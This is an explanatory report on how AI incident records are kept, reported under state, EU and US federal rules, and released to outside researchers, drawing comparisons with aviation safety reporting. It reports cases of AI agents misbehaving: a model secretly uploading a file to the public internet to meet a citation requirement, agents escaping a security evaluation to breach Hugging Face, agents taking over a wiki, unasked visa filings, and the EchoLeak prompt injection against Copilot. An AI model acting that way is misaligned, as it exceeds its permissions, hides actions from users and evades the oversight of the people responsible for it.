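# Access, custody and release of AI incident reports to outside researchers

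## What an incident record is and how it gets out

An AI incident record is everything that someone keeps about a case in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did: the first report, logs, statements, analysis and any final report. The company that built or ran the system usually holds the fullest version. Regulators and defence departments hold other versions, and a few public databases collect newspaper reports. A record's custodian is the body that holds it and decides who may read it. Outside researchers, who study an incident without working for the operator, the developer or the custodian, depend largely on what the custodian releases. The same problem arose earlier in aviation, medicine, nuclear power, road transport and the armed forces, and proposals for AI borrow heavily from those fields.

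There is still no settled definition of an AI incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that existing definitions differ on whether to include events that almost caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, and the EU's AI Act count only events in which harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes alleged "near harm". California's SB 53 requires harm for most of its categories, but makes an exception when a frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and thereby raises catastrophic risk. If a definition excludes near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, there may be no record of them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although aviation has had one for decades.

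### A near miss at Austin

On the morning of 4 February 2023, in dense fog, a controller at Austin, Texas, cleared a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 to take off from the runway on which a FedEx Boeing 767 was about to land. He could not see the 737, and the tower had no equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground. The FedEx crew saw the 737's outline and broke off the landing. The two aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of each other, but none of the 131 people aboard was hurt. These details come from *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates American transport accidents.

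The board learned of the event the same day, and its investigators responded on 6 February. The flight data recorders covered both flights from start to finish. The cockpit voice recorders kept only the most recent two hours of sound. Both aircraft had flown on, one to Cancún and the other to Memphis, before anyone set the recorders aside, so new audio had replaced the recording of the event. There was also no alcohol test result for the controller, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, requested testing more than eight hours after the event, too late for an alcohol test under federal rules.

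Investigators interviewed the pilots, tower staff and a weather office supervisor, FlightGlobal reported from the board's preliminary account. On 30 November 2023 the board opened its public docket, the file of factual evidence from the investigation. According to Flightradar24, it held flight data and full interview transcripts. AVweb's *NTSB Releases New Data On AUS Near-Collision* highlighted the controller's acknowledgement that he could have handled the situation differently. The board did not state a cause until 6 June 2024, sixteen months after the near miss in fog, when its members met to vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. They attributed the near miss chiefly to the controller's assumption that the 737 would be gone before the 767 arrived. They also made seven new recommendations to the FAA and repeated five old ones, including a call for voice recorders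 that keep 25 hours. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, an eight-page version, is now in the board's public database.

A pilot involved in such an event can also create a second, very different record by writing to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with FAA money. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the pilot to clarify a detail. Staff then de-identify the report by removing names and details that would show who reported or who was involved. NASA destroys the originals, and the reports that its analysts choose for full study go into a public database. The FAA is not allowed to ask who filed a report. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports, far more than any board could investigate individually.

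### The layers of a record

The Austin file shows six layers that recur in most fields, though not always under these names: the notification, the raw data, the witness statements, the analysis, the final report and the recommendations. Some are released much more often than others. Final reports and recommendations are usually published because they are written for readers. Raw data and statements were released at Austin because the board publishes its evidence. A docket can be large; the one for a 2022 airshow collision in Dallas ran to more than 1,900 pages, according to NTSB (2024). Military investigators often withhold the same layers under safety privilege, a rule that bars courts, disciplinary boards and the public from seeing statements and analysis gathered to prevent accidents. Working analysis and the original notification tend to remain internal everywhere.

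Publishing the deeper layers reduces the privacy of the people in them. The Austin report refers to the controller only by his job, but it also describes his sleep apnoea and gives his average nightly use of a breathing machine to the minute. His colleagues would easily have recognised him.

### The same layers for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. In September 2026 OpenAI published accounts of six incidents involving its own models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists them. In one fairly ordinary case, a user asked an unreleased model for the names and identifiers of lakes larger than five million square metres. The model found the correct answer with a Python script. The task also required a browser citation, so the model uploaded its file to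 the internet and cited that, without the user's knowledge. OpenAI discovered the behaviour on 25 May and published it about four months later.

That summary covers what happened but includes little about why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of data an investigator would need to find a cause.

Any reconstruction starts with the activity logs. They hold every input and output of the model and of its scaffolding, the surrounding code that passes text between model, user and tools. Much of this is the transcript, which records the system's inputs, outputs, actions and, where the developer kept it, written reasoning. In the lakes case, a transcript might show whether the reasoning treated the upload as a way around the citation rule. It would need careful reading, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process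 that produced its answer.

System documentation and access include the exact model version, its settings and its change history. In serious cases, they also include use of the model itself so that investigators can rerun the event. Investigators could use this material to check, for example, whether a recent round of training had rewarded answers that included citations.

Information about tools covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, who granted that permission, and the tool's state before and after. In this case, it would show how an agent working on a question about lakes was able to write to the public internet.

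Ezell and colleagues link these data to three kinds of cause: faults in how developers built the system, conditions in the task or its surroundings, and what they call cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They consider reasoning traces and the model's responses relevant to all three, but details of the tools relevant only to the task's surroundings. They propose that every incident report include redacted logs (logs with passages removed before release), the model version and basic facts about the tools. Developers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

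Ezell and colleagues found that two public databases that draw on news articles, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, lack all three kinds of data. In their example, a chatbot insulted minority groups, and the AI Incident Database lists "distributional bias" as the cause. Fuller data might have shown whether the instructions given to human raters had skewed the model's training. They also tried their own method on EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. They could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised that they were not and complied anyway, and these two faults probably need different repairs.

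They argue from worked examples. They did not compare the diagnoses of a team given the logs with those of a team given the press coverage, so how much the extra data would improve an investigation is still unknown. It seems hard to dispute, though, that some causes cannot be found without it.

| Layer | What it holds for an AI agent | Who outside the developer usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A user's complaint, an alert from a monitor, an outsider's email | A regulator, where the law demands a report |
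| Raw data | Transcript, model version and settings, tool calls | Almost nobody |
| Witness statements | What engineers, users and victims remember | Almost nobody |
| Analysis | The developer's own search for causes | Readers of a summary, if the developer writes one |
| Final report | Blog post, security advisory or technical report | Everyone, if the developer publishes |
| Recommendations | A patch, new training, tighter monitoring | Everyone, in outline |

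AI records are lost over time, much as the Austin voice recordings were. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. A log kept for only 30 days is useful only if someone notices the problem in that time.

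### How a record gets out

Most incidents never produce a record that an outsider could ask for. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters on the way to a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fit that database's definition. Each filter removes some of the incidents that passed the one before. Shocking output from an American chatbot that goes viral is much more likely to pass them all than a diffuse harm to people who do not speak English. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page lists entries numbered as high as 1,697, but the filters make this large collection a poor sample of AI incidents.

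Publication is the simplest way for an existing record to get out, and the custodian controls it. OpenAI has now undertaken to publish incidents quickly, even before it has fixed the behaviour. Only weeks earlier, it had said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing them, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported. Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective prompted this by finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilding the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders can therefore sometimes assemble a record without a custodian's help if the agent left public traces, but they get only the outer layers. In one case in Transluce's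 *Incident Investigations*, a running series on agents seen on the open internet, both the model and its operator are unknown.

A freedom of information request is a legal demand for records held by a public body, which may refuse only on listed grounds. Companies are not covered, so researchers cannot use a request to obtain a developer's transcripts unless the developer has filed copies with a regulator. Even then, the regulator may be able to withhold them, because trade secrets are a common ground for refusal.

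Through court disclosure, a party to a lawsuit can make its opponent hand over logs, emails and drafts that no agency would have collected. But the material goes to the litigants, often under a confidentiality order, and a settlement may keep it from being read in open court.

A leak needs no one's permission, but the reader cannot tell what the leaker left out, and the leaker may lose a job or face prosecution. Archives open on a timetable, typically decades long, and give historians something closer to the whole file. This route works for government records, but private companies seldom have a comparable duty to keep their files, let alone open them.

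Supervised access lets chosen outsiders read unreleased records under agreed terms on scope, time and publication. In the main AI example so far, OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research into its offices after its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, though the agents' activity had lasted two months. METR's report was 91 pages long, compared with 38 pages for OpenAI's own account of the two months.

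### Four kinds of reader

Calls to "share" incident records can mean quite different things depending on who does the reading.

A regulator needs to know quickly that something happened, who is responsible and whether to intervene. It can often compel disclosure of the rest later and can do its work without publishing anything. Ezell and colleagues doubt that regulators always have the technical staff to analyse what they receive.

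Other companies want to know what went wrong and how to fix it, but they don't need the name of the affected firm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated centre through which developers would share anonymised incident details with trusted peers, with different tiers of access. Such a centre could work very well and still provide no information to anyone outside its membership.

Courts need names, the exact sequence of events and original evidence, so de-identified accounts are of little use to someone suing for damages. American law also bars the use of NTSB reports in civil actions for damages, so the parties must prove their case from other evidence.

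Researchers want many records in a comparable form and, for some of them, enough raw data to check someone else's diagnosis. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that voluntary reporting in health care had left incidents unreported and produced data points that were not comparable.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) would meet these needs with separate versions of each report for public release, reproduction of the event and court cases. To protect privacy, standardised reports would avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain many cases. This is sensible, but "distributional bias" is one such category, and Ezell and colleagues object that it hides the cause. The two proposals are compatible only if some outside researchers receive the fuller version, and the disagreement is largely over which researchers should receive it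 and who sets the terms.

### Four positions and where they part

Supporters of confidential reporting think a custodian should protect reporters' identities and offer them a safe harbour, which is a promise of reduced or no punishment for those who report under stated conditions. People who want to withhold records for security fear that releasing details of a failure will teach others how to cause it again and that witnesses will stop speaking frankly. Advocates of publishing by default would publish the factual evidence unless the custodian can show a specific reason not to. Supporters of supervised access would let vetted outsiders read material that is withheld from the public.

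These positions overlap in practice, and American aviation combines the first with the third. They differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether people stop reporting when they think their reports may be released, which is the assumption behind confidential systems. The second is how much of a record's value redaction removes, since a heavily redacted file may satisfy a publication rule and explain nothing. The third is how much harm delay does. At Austin the evidence took almost ten months to come out, and at OpenAI a short summary took about four. The fourth is whether outsiders with supervised access find things in the records that the custodian missed or didn't mention, since such access is worth the trouble only if they do.

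## Who receives AI incident reports and who may read them

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to a government office. The EU imposes a similar duty, while the US federal government has so far issued warnings and voluntary guidance. The rules differ considerably in what developers must report, to whom and how fast, but much less in who may read the reports and what the public receives. Officials read the reports, and outside researchers get at most a yearly summary without names.

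### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents. The term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of the bill's other duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the legislature defined narrowly. The term covers theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried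 out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer, and it applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. This is only the notification, one of the six layers found in the Austin file. A developer can comply in full without sending the state a transcript, a model version or any analysis of causes.

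The office and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reporting section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full, exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. This exemption is stronger than an ordinary trade-secret exception, under which a requester may obtain a passage by arguing that it is not secret, because it covers the whole report regardless of content. CalMatters (2025) reported that even lawmakers may get incomplete copies, because the state may redact what companies call trade secrets.

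The exemption applies only to the state, so a developer may still publish its own report. Members of the public, including outside researchers, can file reports through the same channel. The office has to review only the reports from developers, and outside researchers cannot read the reports it holds.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and the law does not expressly require publication. The state's register entry for the report, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each year's edition, so the report will probably appear online.

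A researcher probably could not learn much from it. Few companies train models of this size, and an incident that met the definition would probably be widely known already. If the office has only one or two cases in a year, it can either describe them in enough detail that readers could identify the company or give only the number of cases.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind the law, put more weight on openness. It argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so the state needs a system for reporting harms as they occur. It also counted sharing information with the public among the key instruments of transparency. The legislature adopted both ideas but applied public sharing to documents other than incident reports. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and a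 transparency report for each new model. When they redact these, they must describe and justify the redaction, as far as they can without revealing what it protects, and keep the original for five years. The law has no matching rule for incident reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York adopted the same definition and shortened the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The report goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

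These reports are also exempt from freedom of information requests, and remain exempt after the office passes them to another government body. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2028. It could be fuller than California's, because the office must add any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the law it recommends.

New York's office can also write rules. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the bill, lists follow-up reports after an incident among the things the office may require. If the office required them, New York's records would be closer to an investigation file than California's will be, but researchers would still need a way to get access to them.

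Illinois adopted the same definition and reporting deadline. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, gives developers 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The act takes effect at the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), but the first yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2029.

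Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. Among the outsiders these laws mention, the auditor comes closest to having a right to read incident reports. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises without taking notes or copies. The audit also covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and incident reporting is in a separate section. Since a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, an auditor could reasonably ask to see how it handled one. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. If the state receives the unredacted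 report or the auditor's working papers, they are exempt from records requests.

Coverage under all three laws depends on the computing power used in training, which leaves out many systems that could cause an incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that this threshold does not account for how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it uses or where it runs. They add that anyone can download and run open-weight models, so the original developer may never learn of an incident. They want reporting duties along the whole supply chain and less burdensome ways to report, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. New York's system has not opened yet, so there are no figures to check that last claim against.

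Custody of the reports could also move to the federal government. Each state allows developers to comply by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their reports when they file the federal ones, but California's law has no such requirement, so its office could have very little to summarise.

### The federal government

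No federal rule yet requires AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that general laws cover only some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data is exposed in a breach. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

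The White House began to change its position in October 2026. On 4 October, Donald Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

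No law backs this expectation. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, but it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by mid-February 2027. Bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as a bipartisan measure introduced on 23 July.

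Choosing the Pentagon to receive the reports affects who might eventually read them. Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but these accounts of it don't mention access for researchers. The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to the Pentagon but exempts classified material and confidential business information. A report on how a frontier model broke into a computer network could easily qualify as both.

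On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight set by their operator. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, but EchoLeak probably does not, since an attacker wrote the hidden commands.

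This definition is far broader than the states' because it doesn't require a death, a billion dollars in damage or harm outside the company. The agencies also want developers to preserve model weights, logs, reasoning traces and rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them. This is close to the data Ezell and colleagues considered necessary for finding a cause. The agencies say developers should also give timelines and transcripts to the security teams of organisations that their agents have affected, which would let the victims read the raw data too.

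Companies may voluntarily send reports on control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last of the voluntary practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA is to share details with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CAISSI itself is unlikely to publish much. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found that in November it had no permanent leader and had stopped making its research public.

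The companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Whether those auditors will see incident records depends on terms the companies negotiate themselves.

### The European Union

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, set out in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

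Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They have at most 15 days to report, or 10 after a death and 2 if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain no comparable protection for evidence.

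Only the duty in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, has much practical effect today. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules start, Article 73 applies to almost nothing.

A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report. They must also give the AI Office an analysis of the root cause, so it should have more detail than the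 four items that California collects.

That file is confidential. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations, and Article 55 extends the same protection to whatever providers hand over. The Act does not require individual incident reports to be published, and it gives researchers no right to read them. Anyone may still request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules, though the three states do not allow such requests for incident reports. The EU rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, so the Commission will probably refuse requests while a case is open.

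| Regime | What must be reported | To whom | How fast | Who may read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State and federal officials, lawmakers | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Other government bodies, if the office agrees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
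| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State and federal officials, lawmakers | Redacted audits under rules that start in 2028; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU, most powerful models | Serious incidents | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The same authorities, in confidence | No individual reports |
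| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | The same authorities, in confidence | No individual reports |
| US federal practices | Nothing; control incidents and near misses are voluntary | CAISSI and the NSA | No fixed deadline | The agencies | Whatever the developer decides to share |

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls during a security evaluation, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

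California officials nevertheless said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. This is unsurprising, because the law counts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as catastrophic only when the deaths or damage reach the required scale. The Hugging Face breach killed no one, and no one has claimed that it caused a billion dollars in losses. There might have been an argument for reporting it under the deception category, which doesn't require harm, but someone would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

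The result would have been the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. The deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days doesn't matter if no report is required. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the reporting threshold. If that remains true, California's first summary could be empty even though 2026 had many incidents.

In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta write. They add that OpenAI may not have had to report it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said in guidance that cybersecurity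 breaches count, but the guidance does not bind the courts. The investigation may settle whether the breach qualifies. It may also give the AI Office a much fuller record than OpenAI first supplied, but outsiders would have no right to read it.

The breach would almost certainly be a control incident under the October practices, but they came three months too late and would only have encouraged a report. The public therefore knows about the breach only from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the METR investigation that OpenAI allowed, not from disclosures under a reporting law.

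### What GovAI would change

GovAI reads the episode as evidence that the current regimes fail at two jobs: finding incidents and learning from them. The brief, by Zaheed Kara, contains seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
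4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Including near misses would bring the law in line with *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts them as incidents and lists several uses for the information, including testing whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. Those uses need many cases, and there may be none that meet the states' definition. As for evaluations and internal use, the state laws already cover some internal incidents, but only those above the same high threshold.

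Preserving logs and investigating incidents independently would probably help outside researchers most, because they otherwise depend on the developer for both the logs and the diagnosis. But the seven recommendations would not give researchers a right to read reports. The sharing that GovAI proposes is mainly between developers, who already have an agreement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how that agreement is used unclear.

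The main objection to duties this broad is that they would cost a great deal and expose secrets. The cost is real, but it depends on the duty. Giving four short answers on a form takes little work, even if a company files them often. Storing weights, checkpoints and full logs is expensive, and it may conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal data. Investigations take the time of engineers who could be repairing the fault. No one has published a count of near misses at a large developer, so estimates of the total burden are guesses for now. California's legislature included its concern about the burden on smaller companies in the law's findings. A threshold lower than today's but still limited to the largest developers would partly address that concern.

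All three states already keep the reports from the public, so the worry about secrets is stronger for courts and prosecutors than for publication. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. An exemption from records requests does not by itself stop a court from ordering disclosure, unlike the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly. In New York, the office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

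Companies can respond by writing less down or by having lawyers direct the analysis. The National Law Review summary recommends using lawyers because the October practices do not address legal privilege, which protects confidential work done under a lawyer's direction. If developers follow that advice, regulators and other outsiders will find the analysis harder to obtain. The Super Intelligence Force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site.

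## The case for confidential reporting

Supporters of confidential reporting believe that people describe their own mistakes only when nobody can use the description against them. If the custodian keeps the reporter's name secret, everyone who does similar work can learn from an account that would not otherwise exist. American aviation has acted on this argument since 1976, and the Super Intelligence Force followed it when it urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report AI incidents.

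NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 defending the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), traces the system to a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and misread a chart. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. They reported it through their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

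The United pilots' report was candid, but only their own airline learned from it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) therefore withholds the reporter's identity but circulates the report. Other regimes that rely on the same reasoning withhold the report as well, which deprives outside researchers of far more information.

The method in *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* (Reynard, 1992) is to ask people why they did what they did. A flight recorder can show that an aircraft descended too early, but only the crew can explain what they thought the clearance meant. The paper adds that most incidents create no legal liability, so the people involved usually have less to fear from talking than they would after an accident.

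### How NASA's system works

The FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would discourage them from reporting their own violations to the agency. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* says that the FAA had been trying to run its own reporting programme for about a year "without result" by the time it turned to NASA in 1976. NASA had no enforcement role and wanted the data for its research on human performance. Pilots' unions and other industry groups helped to shape the system through an advisory committee, which NASA credits with much of the system's acceptance. The paper also explains that an airline's own programme is not enough, because a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors.

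The FAA's promise to reporters is narrower than its usual name, immunity, suggests. The agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets four conditions, which NASA's briefing reproduces:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.
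4. The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Under FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the current policy, NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities without removing the reporter's name. The protection is mainly for honest mistakes that harm nobody. A similar scheme for AI would suit an engineer who noticed that a test environment had been left open to the internet, but it would probably be of little use to that engineer after agents had escaped through the gap and broken into another company.

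The reporter's name, address and date are on a strip at the top of the form. After any follow-up call and the analysis, NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA also deletes its own copy of those details and destroys the original report, so the reporter then has the only document linking them to the report. If a court later ordered NASA to identify the reporter, NASA would have no record of who it was.

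The public database keeps the reporter's narrative and the analysts' coding, and combines multiple reports of one event into a single record. NASA replaces the names of real airports with "ZZZ". According to the FAA, until 1995 NASA also removed the make and model of the aircraft. That must have made it very hard to study a fault in a particular type.

Users now search the open database more than 2,100 times a month. NASA's staff also run searches on request. Between 2014 and 2023, they received 58 requests from the FAA, 43 from airlines, 12 from the media, two from educational institutes and one from a student. Outside researchers seem to rely on the open database and rarely need to ask for help.

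Reports can also lead directly to repairs. NASA has no power to order such changes, but by the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts to airports, the FAA and others. After one of that year's alerts, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

The database is much better for finding hazards than for counting them. Nobody checks most reports, and the FAA warns that even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people may also understate their own fault. The FAA therefore advises against using the data to measure trends, and NASA says voluntary reports are not a representative sample. A researcher who doubts a narrative cannot interview its author or check it against flight recorder data. NASA has also destroyed the original reports, whereas a custodian that only redacts reports keeps originals that someone might release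 later.

### Investigation files

An accident investigator cannot offer the same anonymity, because people at the airline know who was flying. Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, instead restricts how investigation records are used. It protects cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical details, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' analysis and the draft final report. Investigators may include parts of this material in the published final report only when they are relevant to the analysis, and may not make public the names of the people involved.

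Each country designates an authority, which may be a court, that can lift this protection after weighing the benefit of disclosure against its likely effect on the current investigation and future ones. If someone wants the record for a trial or a disciplinary case, the authority must first find that an important fact cannot be established without it. The authority then considers, among other things, why the record exists, what the requester intends to do with it, whether the people concerned consent and whether the record can be de-identified.

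A researcher who agrees to safeguards and asks only for de-identified statements could do fairly well under some of those headings. But the predicted harm from release is that future witnesses will be less frank, and a single requester has no obvious way to disprove that prediction.

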